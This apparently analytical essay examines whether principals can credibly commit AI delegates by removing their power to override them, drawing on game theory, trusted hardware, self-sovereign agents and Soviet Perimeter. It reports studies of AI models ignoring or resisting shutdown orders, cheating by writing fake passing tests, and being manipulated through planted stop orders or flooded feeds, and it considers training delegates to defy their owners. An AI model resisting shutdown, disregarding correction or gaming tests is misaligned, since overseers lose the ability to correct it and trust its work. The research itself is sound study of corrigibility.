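The participants behaved more as van Damme and Hurkens would expect. In each version of Huck and Müller's experiment, 20 first movers played five rounds against different partners. With 1% noise, the number who pressed rose from 13 in the first round to 19 in the last. With 10% noise it rose from 7 to 14, and in the last round 12 of the 13 second movers who received the report "pressed" gave way. Noise seems to have discouraged people from pressing at first, but this effect mostly faded with experience.

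In this experiment, though, the errors were random, determined by drawing numbered chips from an urn. A principal who kept her override would try to cause the error herself, so it matters whether an inspection can catch her. Suppose an inspector finds a hidden override with probability *d* and never reports one that isn't there. The rival holds if the inspector finds an override and yields otherwise. A principal who has removed her override gets 5. One who has hidden it gets 5 if she escapes detection and 1 if she doesn't, for an average of 5 − 4*d*.

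An inspector who misses most hidden overrides still gives her some reason to be honest. Bagwell's difficulty does not arise, because the rival can't dismiss a positive finding as a mistake. But if the override is also worth *v* to her for other reasons, such as correcting errors, she will remove it only if 4*d* is greater than *v*. If the inspector catches one hidden override in ten, for example, she will keep an override whose other uses are worth more than 0.4 to her.

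Inspection also costs the rival time and money. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) shows that in many standard games, even a small cost of observing the first mover's action can leave both sides with the same payoffs as if the action were unobservable. If the rival is already sure what she has done, he won't pay to check, and if he won't check, she has no reason to do it. As with noise, this may not hold in every setting. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) finds that when the second mover in a contest can buy more or less precise information, there is an equilibrium with randomized choices that fully preserves the value of commitment.

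The rival may refuse to look at the principal's evidence even if inspection is free. Once he knows that the delegate cannot relent, he gets 1 in chicken. If the principal knows beforehand that he will never look, they play the original game, where he can expect 5/3. Poulsen's B players gained in a similar way when they visibly chose not to see A's demand. Refusing to look is dangerous if the principal has already bound herself, since the rival may then hold and cause a collision. A supplier deciding whether to ship on credit, by contrast, gains from being able to trust the payment. People should therefore be more willing to examine proof that an override is gone when it supports a promise than when it supports a threat.

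### What a program can prove

An AI delegate can be easier to examine than a human one. A rival can't inspect an insurance company's lawyer to find out whether he would go to court, but a firm can publish its agent's code or give the rival a copy to test. Some theorists study programs that read each other's code before they act. Testing is less conclusive for a system built on a large language model, because the rival can try only some of the situations in which the agent might back down.

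The rival must also know that the copy he examined is the one he is dealing with. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of how AI and cryptographic technology can be combined, note that people often suspect organizations of running a different program from the one they claim to run. They describe three kinds of "trusted computer" that can help:

- A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a computer chip that isolates a program from the machine's administrator. The chip can issue a signed certificate, called a remote attestation, that identifies the code running inside.
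- Verifiable computing produces a mathematical proof that a particular program generated a particular output, usually at much less cost to the checker than repeating the work.
- A blockchain is a shared record that many computers maintain together. It can run small programs, called smart contracts, which all those computers execute and check.

Each can provide evidence that a particular program ran as written, which Allen and colleagues call computational integrity. They distinguish this from availability, which means the program will keep running. A commitment may need both, because even a perfect certificate that a delegate will refuse every offer below $16,000 does not help much if the owner can disconnect the machine and send a more flexible delegate.

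Blockchains offer better availability. Allen and colleagues point out that Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade, although other chains have had several. But blockchains are poorly suited to running large AI models. One developer interviewed for a study of such agents said it cannot be done, and that attested hardware is the only workable solution. So in practice, the blockchain may hold the money and a few fixed rules while the AI runs on somebody's machine.

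These technologies also don't guarantee that the information reaching the program is true. Allen and colleagues explain that a trusted computer can show that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that it is raining. If a delegate will make a concession whenever a certain source reports a change in the market, anyone who controls that source can override the delegate, even though nobody can change its code.

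### Who could still step in

A principal may honestly say that she has no override while several other parties still have one.

| Who | What they may still be able to do | What the rival would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Change, retrain or withdraw it | Whether the delegate depends on the developer's service or has its own fixed copy |
| Cloud host | Suspend the account or stop the machine | Whether the delegate's task would continue elsewhere |
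| Owner of the hardware | Unplug it | What happens to the demand or payment if the delegate goes silent |
| Holder of the update keys | Replace the program or its instructions | Who holds the keys, and what rules govern their use |
| Platform or bank | Freeze the delegate's accounts | Whether the delegate can act without them |
| Chip maker | Issue a false certificate, or sell a flawed chip | Whether the maker is honest and competent |

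The rival needs to know only whether anyone would use one of these powers to save the principal from a collision or to let her escape a promise. A cloud host that would stop a delegate only for a crime is unlikely to rescue her from a bad negotiation, though it would be a much greater concern if she owned it.

Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* describes TEE_HEE, an experiment in which an AI agent had exclusive control of an account on X (formerly Twitter) and a cryptocurrency wallet. The agent's makers wanted to prove that no person was writing its posts. Nobody could have checked a promise to forget the password, so they had a program inside attested hardware create the credentials and keep them there. They also published the code so that others could compare it with the hardware's certificate.

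But the makers kept some powers, and disclosed them. They could not alter the agent, but they could turn off the single machine it ran on, and after seven days the system would release the account credentials to them. The language model that wrote the agent's posts ran outside the sealed hardware, and the makers relied on an outside company to run it faithfully. In a negotiation that ended within the seven days, the later release of the credentials would not weaken a commitment, but the makers' ability to turn off the machine might, for instance by letting them stop a promised payment.

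### Agents that hold their own keys

TEE_HEE belongs to a small movement that builds what its members call self-sovereign agents. In *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) use the term for agents that, once launched, hold their own cryptographic keys and make decisions without human intervention. They interviewed 13 people involved with such agents, mostly developers and founders, and analyzed recordings of ten public talks. They recruited the interviewees through the industry and referrals, so the findings describe the views of people already interested in the idea.

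The main motive Hu and colleagues found was trust. One interviewee said that investors trust these agents because the agent holds the keys to the assets, so no person can suddenly sell them off. Another asked how people who deposit money with an AI agent could know that nobody would hijack it, and said the only solution was to run it in sealed hardware and prove each decision. Others distrusted centralized systems in which one company or administrator can change the rules. These people want to make promises believable. None of the motives reported in the study involves threatening anyone or getting a better price from a rival.

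Control over the agents was a matter of degree. The developer who gave the answer about deposits had built an agent whose email and Twitter accounts he could not access. But he also described keys for governing updates, which could be held by one person, several people acting together, or an online organization that votes. Whoever holds those keys can override the agent. A manager at a financial technology firm pointed out that the AI models and the logic connecting them were not on a blockchain, and that the agents' interactions happened on centralized platforms. A game developer said that most agents "collapse when you cut off data feeds or API access" (the connection to outside services they use).

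Hu and colleagues nonetheless describe agents on this kind of infrastructure as unstoppable by design, with no kill switch by default. The interviews suggest that this is the goal, but that most existing agents fall short of it. One interviewee's team had not issued the digital coin linked to its agent, but said "we control its liveliness, so legally we remain responsible for whatever it does".

Outsiders can easily misjudge how much control people have over an agent. Hu and colleagues present Truth Terminal, a chatbot launched in 2024, as the first agent of this type, and say that it managed its own Twitter account and wallet. The investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in Bitcoin, and fans created a digital coin around it that reached a speculative value of $1 billion. Hu and colleagues say that supporters trusted such agents because there was no human operator to manipulate them. But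 Nous Research cites Truth Terminal as an agent whose independence nobody could verify, because a person had to copy and post its responses. If Nous Research is right, supporters were relying on a commitment that nobody had made.

The builders also disagreed about whether to keep a way of stopping their agents. Hu and colleagues argue that a kill switch defeats the purpose, because it leaves a human in control. Yet one developer had added a switch to Spore.fun, a platform where agents issue digital coins and create new agents. If an agent's market value fell for two weeks, the server would stop running it. Another interviewee wanted human "counselors" who could veto unusual or risky actions. Investors can see in advance when a switch with a fixed public trigger will operate, which they can't do if the owner can use it at will.

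Others may still be able to manipulate an agent that its owner cannot control. On Spore.fun, adversaries filled one agent's Twitter feed with messages about a token until the agent believed that it owned the token. A rival who can change what an agent believes doesn't need to get the owner to recall it, and the owner may be unable to undo the change.

Fully independent agents still appear to be rare. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of AI agents and blockchains, finds that most systems assist humans and few combine full autonomy with cryptographic proof of their reasoning. Qu, Zhao and colleagues expect this to change. In *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), they argue that self-sovereign agents, AI systems that can pay for and extend their own operation without human involvement, are a near-term possibility. Allen and colleagues list unstoppable autonomous agents among the dangers of combining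 AI with cryptocurrency, but say that researchers still need to establish which of these threats are realistic.

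## What the principal loses with the power to correct

A principal who has convinced her rival that she can't recall her delegate also can't recall it when it goes wrong. The delegate may have misunderstood her instructions, or someone may have fed it false information, as happened to the agent on Spore.fun. She has to weigh what she gains from commitment against the value of correction, which is the expected gain from being able to stop or change the delegate after she learns more.

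### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) gives a simple way to calculate the value of the power to correct. A robot is considering an action that would be worth *U* to a human, but it is unsure what *U* is. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or tell the human its plan and wait for her decision. In the basic version, the human knows *U* and is rational, so she lets the robot act if *U* is positive and switches it off if *U* is negative.

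Without consulting her, the robot can only go by the average value of the action, E[*U*]. It acts if the average is positive and switches itself off otherwise, which is worth max(E[*U*], 0). If it waits, she lets through only the good cases, which is worth E[max(*U*, 0)]. Her veto is therefore worth

E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0).

Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth 4 or −2 to the human. If the robot acts without asking, she gets 1 on average. With a veto, she gets 4 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2, so the veto is worth 1. A veto never makes a rational human worse off, because she can always let the robot do what it would have done anyway.

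If *U* follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, then E[max(*U*, 0)] = *μ*Φ(*μ*/*σ*) + *σφ*(*μ*/*σ*). Here Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the given value, and *φ* is its density. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, the expected value is 0.69 + 0.70, or about 1.40. The veto is therefore worth about 0.40, the gain over the mean of 1. The human would use it 31% of the time and avoid an average loss of 1.28 each time. If the mean were 3, the veto would be worth only 0.06, because the action would seldom be bad. If the mean stayed at 1 but the standard deviation were 4, the veto would be worth 1.15.

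Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the robot would leave its off switch alone. A robot that wants whatever the human wants gains as much as she does from waiting for her decision, so it has a reason to keep the switch working. This holds only if it treats her decision as evidence about *U*. If it assumes the switch is triggered at random, it gains nothing by waiting.

The robot must also estimate its own uncertainty accurately. If it believes that the standard deviation is 0.5 when it is really 2, it will estimate the value of waiting at 0.004 instead of 0.40. Even a small drawback to waiting would then lead it to act without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct, and that an underconfident one will be ineffective because it can't tell which actions are worth proposing. In their simulations, making the robot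 more uncertain than the evidence justified reduced the value it produced, more so when it had more actions to choose from.

Other ways of keeping an agent correctable can have drawbacks too. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) criticises a method that trains agents to have no preference about how long they keep running. In his example, an agent has two steps to collect coins and can press a button to get three more steps. An ordinary agent presses the button to collect more coins, but an agent trained by this method presses it only half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring.

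### When the overseer makes mistakes

The veto is worth less if the person holding it judges badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. To model less extreme cases, they assume the human lets an action go ahead with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/*β*)). When *β* is close to 0, she almost always decides correctly. As *β* rises, her decisions become more random, though she still makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake.

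For normally distributed beliefs, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove that the robot should defer to her only if

|*μ*| ≤ *σ*²/(2*β*).

If the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 2, the agent should defer as long as *β* is no more than 2. An overseer with a *β* of 2 would let through an action worth −2 about 27% of the time, and would stop an action worth +2 just as often. Across all the actions she might face, the losses she avoids by stopping bad ones equal the gains she gives up by stopping good ones. If she were any less reliable, she would do better without the veto, even if she had no rival to impress.

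A confident robot therefore needs a better overseer. If the mean were 4 instead of 1, *β* could be no more than 1/2. The threshold also assumes that waiting has no downside, which may not hold when several agents compete to act first.

### Setting the loss against the gain

The following example is invented for illustration and uses the payoffs from the game of chicken. With a correctable delegate, the principal gets 5/3, as in the unsettled game. With a bound delegate, she gets 5 unless the delegate makes an error that an override would have prevented. This happens with probability *e*, and she then loses *L* instead of getting 5. Her expected payoff from binding the delegate is

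5(1 − *e*) − *eL* = 5 − *e*(5 + *L*).

This is more than 5/3 only if

*e* < (10/3)/(5 + *L*).

If an error costs 100, she should bind the delegate only if the probability of an error is below 3.2%. If an error costs 1,000, the limit is 0.33%, or about one deal in 300, because at that rate an override would be worth about as much as the commitment.

The value of correction in the earlier example, 0.40, is small beside a commitment gain of 10/3, but the example leaves out disasters. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, the chance of an outcome worse than −9 is less than one in three million. For a delegate that can do serious damage, most of the value of correction may come from disasters that are rare but far more likely than that.

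The limits rise to 3.8% and 0.40% if the rival can make an irreversible move against a delegate that the principal can still recall, because she then gets 1 instead of 5/3 and binding gains her more. The limits also rise if the override is unreliable, because the correctable delegate would then do damage too. If the override would catch only half of the errors, the limit for *L* = 100 is 6.2%.

The risk of binding a delegate grows the longer it stays bound. Suppose that a bound delegate has a 0.1% chance each day of making a serious error, and that the principal gains from the commitment in only one negotiation. Binding the delegate is then worthwhile for up to 32 days if an error causes a loss of 100, but for only three days if the loss is 1,000.

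She may also have trouble estimating *e*. To be 95% confident that it is below 3.2%, she would need to see 93 deals in a row without an error. For a limit of 0.33%, she would need about 900. Those trials would also have to resemble the negotiation in which she plans to bind the delegate, and a rival who wants to exploit the delegate will look for situations the trials did not cover.

### Costs that fall on other people

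An agent's errors may harm people other than the principal. Suppose an electricity company gives an agent irrevocable power to disconnect customers who break a payment deal, and the agent disconnects a hospital by mistake. The company would lose some revenue and perhaps a lawsuit, but the patients could suffer much greater harm.

If the principal bears only a share *s* of the cost, her own limit becomes (10/3)/(5 + *sL*).

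| Total cost of an error | Share the principal bears | Error rate below which binding pays her |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | All | 3.2% |
| 1,000 | All | 0.33% |
| 1,000 | One tenth | 3.2% |

When the error rate is 1% and an error costs 1,000, a principal who bears a tenth of the cost expects to gain 3.95 by binding the delegate, 2.28 more than with a delegate she can correct. Other people bear an expected loss of 9. If she bore the whole cost, she would expect to lose 5.05 by binding the delegate, so she would keep the override.

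Making the principal legally liable for the full amount might not be enough. A firm with assets of 100 can't lose much more than 100, whatever a court orders it to pay, so it would treat an error costing 1,000 much as it would treat one costing 100. The principals with the most reason to bind their delegates may therefore be the least able to compensate anyone for the results.

### Holding the line against the owner

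A principal may want to override a delegate that is working perfectly, as well as one that has made an error. In chicken, if the rival doesn't yield, the delegate must carry out its threat and collide, which gives the principal 0. She would want to stop it at that point, because yielding would give her 1.

This conflicts with corrigibility. In the off-switch game, carrying out the threat is now worth −1 to the principal compared with yielding. If the delegate asks before carrying it out, she will say no, and if it already knows her payoffs, it will yield without asking. Removing the off switch therefore does not bind a delegate to the threat if it wants whatever its principal wants at the time. A rival who understood this would hold firm and wait for the delegate to back down.

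To stand firm in a confrontation, the delegate must give her earlier instructions more weight than her present wishes. She might try to arrange this by having it treat any order she gives during the confrontation as it would treat the toddler's. In the off-switch model, this means giving it a high estimate of *β*. Suppose its belief about an action's value to her has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. If it puts *β* at 5, it will act without consulting her, even if she is a perfect judge and her veto would be worth 0.40. It will therefore ignore her when she has spotted a mistake as well as when she panics.

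Some designs aim to make an agent both determined and obedient. Thorstad argues that an agent with a reason to keep running need not resist an order to stop, and compares it to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting off the street but would rather drop it if its owner tells it to.

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, shows how to build a goal with a similar structure. Suppose an agent earns 10 points for finishing a task, but its owner will ask it to stop. It could disable its off switch, losing 1 point. Under its original goal, ignoring the request earns 10, disabling the switch earns 9 and obeying earns 0. Under Hudson's new goal, each plan gets the score it would have earned if the agent were free to ignore requests, plus a small bonus, say 0.5, for accepting them. Working normally and accepting requests now scores 10.5, while disabling the switch and accepting them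 scores 9.5, so the agent works as well as before and stops when told. In two experiments in simple simulated environments, agents learned such goals and behaved as intended.

A delegate with this kind of goal would bargain as hard as an uncorrectable one until its principal told it to give way. But a rival who knew that the principal could do this would hold out until she did. Hudson's argument that the new goal does not reduce performance assumes that the world responds to the agent's actions in the same way whatever its goal is. That assumption fails when a rival holds firm because the delegate is corrigible. So even if corrigibility does not reduce an agent's performance when it works alone, it can make the agent perform much worse when it bargains.

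The principal doesn't need to build an AI agent that disobeys her if she can bind herself by other means. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes "soft" commitment devices, which change someone's incentives, from "hard" ones, which remove some of their options. If she locks a payment into a contract that nobody can cancel, her AI system can remain obedient in everything else, but she still can't correct an error in the payment.

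### Change of mind or correction of error

Ideally, the delegate would refuse orders that come from a change of mind and obey those that correct an error. Work on corrigibility has generally not needed this distinction. Hudson lists three reasons why a developer might want to change an agent's goal. The developer may have specified the goal incorrectly, the agent may misapply what it learned when it meets new situations, or the developer's own preferences may have changed. A corrigible agent accepts changes made for any of these reasons. A delegate that makes a threat has to resist some changes that come from new preferences, but its owner would still want to be able to correct mistakes.

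One way to tell a correction from a change of mind is to ask what the principal would have wanted when she bound the delegate, if she had foreseen the present situation. If she had foreseen that the rival might hold, she would still have told the delegate to hold, because the threat would not work otherwise, so stopping the delegate now is a change of mind. If she had foreseen that the delegate would threaten the wrong company, she would have told it not to, so stopping it is a correction.

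Some cases are harder to classify. Suppose the rival holds out because he never received the demand, or because he has gone bankrupt and cannot meet it. The principal would probably have wanted an exception in either case, since punishing him achieves nothing. But if the delegate makes exceptions for rivals who can't comply, a rival who can comply has a reason to pretend he can't.

The delegate can't rely on the order to tell the cases apart. When the rival has held, the principal wants to stop the delegate whether or not it has made an error. If the chance of an error was 1% before she gave the order, it is still 1% afterwards. The order is much more informative before the rival has moved or after he has yielded, because she then has little reason to interfere with a delegate that is doing well. If she always stops it when it has made an error and otherwise does so only once in a thousand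 times, an order to stop raises the probability of an error from 1% to 91%.

Thorstad argues that a human's request to shut down is a credible signal that carrying on may have terrible results, so an agent that cares about those results should comply. His argument is strongest when the human has no other motive for asking. A principal facing a collision has an obvious other motive, as does one who has received goods on credit and now wants to stop the payment.

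The principal could explain her reasons, but she would have an incentive to call every change of mind an error. If the delegate took her word, the rival would expect her to lie and would refuse to yield. Someone else would therefore have to check her claim. The checker could make some mistakes without destroying the commitment, since the rival still yields if there is more than a 4/5 chance that the checker will reject a false claim. But the checker would also have to accept true claims quickly enough to prevent the damage, and be someone neither side could bribe.

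### How AI agents respond to orders to stop

Technical checks on an override usually establish who gave an order. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI models with such a check. It inserted an order to stop at various points in recordings of agents working on programming tasks, and recorded what each model did next. The model could ask for verification that the order carried its trusted operator's digital signature. Hudson similarly requires an agent to accept changes only through "proper channels", which its developers can define as widely or narrowly as they like. A signature can show that an order came from the principal, but not whether she is correcting an error or acting out of fear.

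Most models nearly always complied. Over 63,000 trials, the average rate of non-compliance ranged from 0.8% to 3.6% across three sets of tasks. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate on any set, at 11.7%. Some models carried on even after the check confirmed the order. In the trials based on real developers' sessions, such cases made up 60.8% of non-compliance. The models' stated reason was often to finish their work, and one treated a warning about its budget as a reason to hurry.

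These rates are much too low to give an owner a commitment. An agent that ignores 12% of orders to stop is far below the 4/5 threshold at which the rival yields in chicken. The rates are still high enough to worry her, because the agent might ignore her when she needs to correct it.

Biyani and colleagues also ran tests without the signature check. In some, they hid a fake stop order in the files or data the agent was reading, so the right response was to ignore it. The table gives the results for one set of tasks, Terminal-Bench 2, in which agents work through a computer's command line.

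| Model | Ignored real orders, with signature check | Ignored real orders, without check | Stopped for fake orders, without check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

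Without a signature check, models that were good at ignoring fake orders tended to ignore real ones too, although DeepSeek V4 Pro did fairly well on both. In a negotiation, the rival would have the strongest motive to plant a fake order, so a delegate that is easy to stop may let the rival override it too. The signature check removed most of the problem for Fable 5, which went from ignoring 23% of real orders to ignoring none. That result is encouraging for telling one sender from another, but it is little evidence that an agent can tell apart two orders from the same sender.

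The tests are limited evidence about delegates that make threats. They gave the agent no reason to doubt that its principal would later be glad it had stopped. Biyani and colleagues also measured only how agents responded to an order, not whether they would try to prevent one.

Clear instructions can greatly reduce a model's resistance to shutdown. Thorstad reviews an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which three leading models avoided a shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials to finish a list of math problems. Telling them to allow the shutdown reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind, explaining exactly how to comply eliminated the resistance in all three models they tested. Thorstad concludes that such results are weak evidence that future systems will resist shutdown when the danger is serious and the reasons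 are clear. A principal who trained her delegate to resist her would lose much of this reassurance, because the delegate would have learned to disregard the kind of instructions that made these models comply.

### Whether disobedience would spread

The principal might limit the damage if she could train a delegate to ignore her in one kind of confrontation and obey her everywhere else. No published experiment appears to have tested this directly by training a model to hold a position against its principal's later orders and then checking whether it also ignores her corrections. Several recent studies address parts of this question.

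Developers already train models to ignore some instructions. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) uses an instruction hierarchy, which ranks messages by their source. The model's provider ranks first, followed by the application's developer, the user and any outside tools. The OpenAI researchers gave GPT-5-Mini simple rules from a high-ranking source, such as never to reveal a PIN, while another model wrote lower-ranking messages to try to make GPT-5-Mini break them.

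The training carried over to attacks and tasks that the model had not seen. Its average score on 16 tests of resistance rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The model still complied with harmless requests. Its score on one test of this barely changed, from 0.91 to 0.90, and its score on another, which resembled its training, rose from 0.79 to 1.00. It did slightly worse in ordinary conversation, where its win rate against an older model fell from 71% to 66%.

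Guo and colleagues had guarded against needless refusal by including training tasks in which refusing counted as failure. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) similarly describes adding harmless requests that contain words like "ignore" and "forget", so that the model doesn't learn to treat the words themselves as an attack. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) reports that performance on tasks without conflicting instructions stayed about the same after training.

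So a model can learn to disregard one source without disregarding everyone. An owner could use this method to bind her delegate by putting her demand in a high-ranking message and giving all her later orders a lower rank. But the delegate would then ignore any later order that conflicted with the demand, including one that pointed out a mistake in it. And if she could still edit the high-ranking message, she would not be bound.

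Other studies suggest that trained behavior can be hard to contain. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) examines models that learned during training to cheat on programming tasks by writing a fake test that their own code would always pass. They cheated 49.8% of the time when given the same general instructions as in training, and 53.6% of the time when explicitly told not to. Adding a constraint to the training suppressed the cheating. The result shows that a later instruction may fail to stop behavior that training has rewarded, even though the models had not learned to disobey as such.

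Resistance to shutdown can also appear as a side effect of training on something else. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) used an automated search to find sets of ordinary-looking training examples that change a model's behavior in unexpected ways. Of 64 such datasets, 67% increased resistance to shutdown, although the search had targeted that behavior in only eight. Machine-learning researchers asked to predict the effects of these 64 datasets correctly named an effect in 63% of trials, when guessing would have been right half the time.

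This finding is a reason for caution, but it may overstate the danger. Ye and colleagues used a very small model to find the datasets and measured replies to single messages. They report that the effects were often modest and sometimes disappeared when they repeated the training. They also suspect that the training mainly made the model more willing to answer questions about shutdown, which it had previously answered with disclaimers or standard refusals.

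Developers may be able to prevent some of this spread. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad habit makes it behave badly in general. In most cases, stopping the training early avoided the problem completely while keeping over 90% of the performance on the task. This worked for training on programming code, which had little to do with the questions that tested for misalignment. It worked less well for training on reckless medical advice, where the misalignment emerged early and was inseparable from learning the task. Training a delegate to defy its principal may be closer to the medical case, because defiance is what the delegate is being trained to do.

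## Automated nuclear retaliation

Nuclear retaliation is the hardest test of the case for giving up an override. A government may threaten to answer a nuclear attack with one of its own, but retaliating after the attack would kill millions of people without bringing anyone back. An attacker might therefore hope that the surviving leaders would decide against it. Automatic retaliation by a machine would remove that hope, but nobody could stop the machine if it made a mistake.

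### Kahn's doomsday machine

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, described such a machine in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He asked readers to imagine that the United States could build a $10 billion device whose only function was to destroy all human life. It would sit thousands of feet underground, out of the enemy's reach, connected to a computer and to hundreds of sensors across the country. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States, the computer would set it off. Air Force Magazine later reprinted the passage as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014).

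Kahn thought that, coding errors aside, this looked like the ideal deterrent against a direct attack. A Soviet leader who ordered one would kill himself and his whole population, and no American would have to decide to retaliate. Removing that decision mattered because, as Kahn remarked in an extract collected in *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010), once a president's anger had cooled, revenge might make less sense to him than making the best of a bad situation.

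According to Wohlstetter, Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to cause accidents, and controllable. It is hard to make a deterrent both inexorable and controllable.

Kahn rejected the doomsday machine as "not sufficiently controllable". It made deterrence as likely as possible to work, but he objected that if deterrence failed anyway, the machine would automatically kill too many people and nobody could intervene. Removing the computer would not have satisfied him, because he doubted that any Western government would pay to give a few individuals the power to end human life. He expected that most decision-makers would rather accept a large risk of surprise attack, or make concessions that amounted to surrender.

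Other people seem to have shared his priorities. According to Wohlstetter, Kahn reported asking people to choose between two systems. One was safe from attack but carried a 1% risk of accidental war, while the other was safe from accidents but vulnerable to a clever attack. Most chose the second.

Kahn also imagined a version of the machine that would enforce a long list of prohibitions on the Soviets. He predicted that the Soviets would rush to build their own machine with their own list. The two lists would almost certainly conflict, because the first item on each would probably be a ban on the other side building a doomsday machine.

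He had once worried that some colonel would try to order the device, but he found that everyone rejected it. Besides the moral and political objections, he thought the United States and the Soviet Union had too much to lose to risk it. He was less confident about future powers, one of which might be "desperate or ambitious enough to gamble all".

### How Perimeter worked

The Soviet Union later built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, which resembled Kahn's machine in a few respects. It came online in 1985, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*. It was designed to launch ordinary nuclear missiles, and it left the last decision to a person.

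Two recent accounts describe how it worked: Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, and Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*. Podvig warns that the record is fragmentary and relies mostly on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. Put together, the accounts give the following sequence:

1. In peacetime, Soviet missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. If the leaders received a warning of attack, they could issue a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for sending one. This command also authorized a reserve command post to order a launch under certain conditions.
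2. A network of radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear explosion.
3. If the sensors detected one, the system checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership.
4. If the link was dead, the system treated the leaders as dead too and transferred launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker.
5. The officer could then fire command missiles, which would send the launch order directly to individual silos and bypass the rest of the chain of command.

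HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, a page on a radio hobbyists' wiki, adds that the system would shut down and leave the decision to the leaders if the link still worked and there were no further signs of attack for a period of probably 15 minutes to an hour.

The leaders could issue the preliminary command on uncertain evidence because it was not an order to launch. Podvig believes several people had to agree to it, probably the General Secretary, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff. He says outsiders do not know how much freedom the officers at the reserve post had.

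### Commitment or survival

Perimeter could have been a commitment, meant to convince the United States that retaliation would follow even if Soviet leaders would rather avoid it. Or it could have been meant to ensure that someone could still order retaliation after the leaders were dead.

The officer in the bunker counts against the commitment explanation. He would have had the same reasons to hesitate as the leaders he replaced, since his country would already have suffered a nuclear attack and launching would only kill more people. Schelling's advice was to choose a delegate who was known to be stubborn, but Perimeter gave the decision to whoever was on duty. The officer was useful for the survival of command, however, because he made retaliation possible and could refuse to launch if he thought the sensors were wrong.

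The Soviet leaders also gave up very little, because Perimeter passed on the decision to retaliate only if they were dead or unable to communicate, when they could not have used an override anyway. An American government that knew about the system would have learned that killing those leaders would not prevent retaliation, but it would not have learned whether they would retaliate if they survived.

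The Soviet Union's secrecy about Perimeter is further evidence against commitment as the motive. In an interview broadcast by KPBS (2009), the journalist Nicholas Thompson said he thought Perimeter had much the same effect as an American practice of keeping aircraft in the air 24 hours a day, except that the Americans told the Soviets about theirs to deter them. *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (ABC News) reports that when Thompson described Perimeter to James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that."

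Perimeter's secrecy alone does not rule out that it was meant as a commitment. The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) quotes Thompson's explanation that the Soviets were secretive in general and feared the Americans would disable the system if they knew about it. A government might want to advertise a commitment but decide that this would make it too easy to sabotage. Thompson's most interesting reason, however, was that the Soviets also built Perimeter "to deter themselves".

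He seems to have meant that it reduced the pressure to launch on an uncertain warning. Suppose that a leader receives a warning that is genuine with probability *p*. If he launches at once and the warning is false, he has started a nuclear war by mistake. If he waits and the warning is genuine, he may lose the chance to retaliate, unless his forces can still do so without him, which has probability *r*. If he thinks these two errors are equally bad, he should launch at once only if *p*(1 − *r*) is greater than 1 − *p*, which means

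*p* > 1/(2 − *r*).

If nobody could retaliate after a leader's death, he would launch once he thought a warning of attack was more likely than not to be genuine. If there were a 90% chance that his forces could retaliate without him, he would wait unless he was at least 91% sure. An automated retaliation system can restrain him in this way even if the enemy doesn't know it exists, because only he has to believe it would work.

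Podvig's account fits this explanation. He writes that the Soviet command system let leaders delay the decision to retaliate until an attack was confirmed, normally by nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. They were under no pressure to launch their missiles before an attack destroyed them. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15% of mobile missile launchers would survive an attack, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

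The strongest evidence against commitment is a proposal that Soviet leaders did not adopt. Documents from the 1980s show that officials discussed a fully automatic mode, which the leaders would switch on during a "threatening period" while notifying the adversary. This would have been a commitment in Schelling's sense, because no human could have relented and the adversary would have known it. According to Podvig, the idea did not have enough support among the leadership, and the system never operated in this mode.

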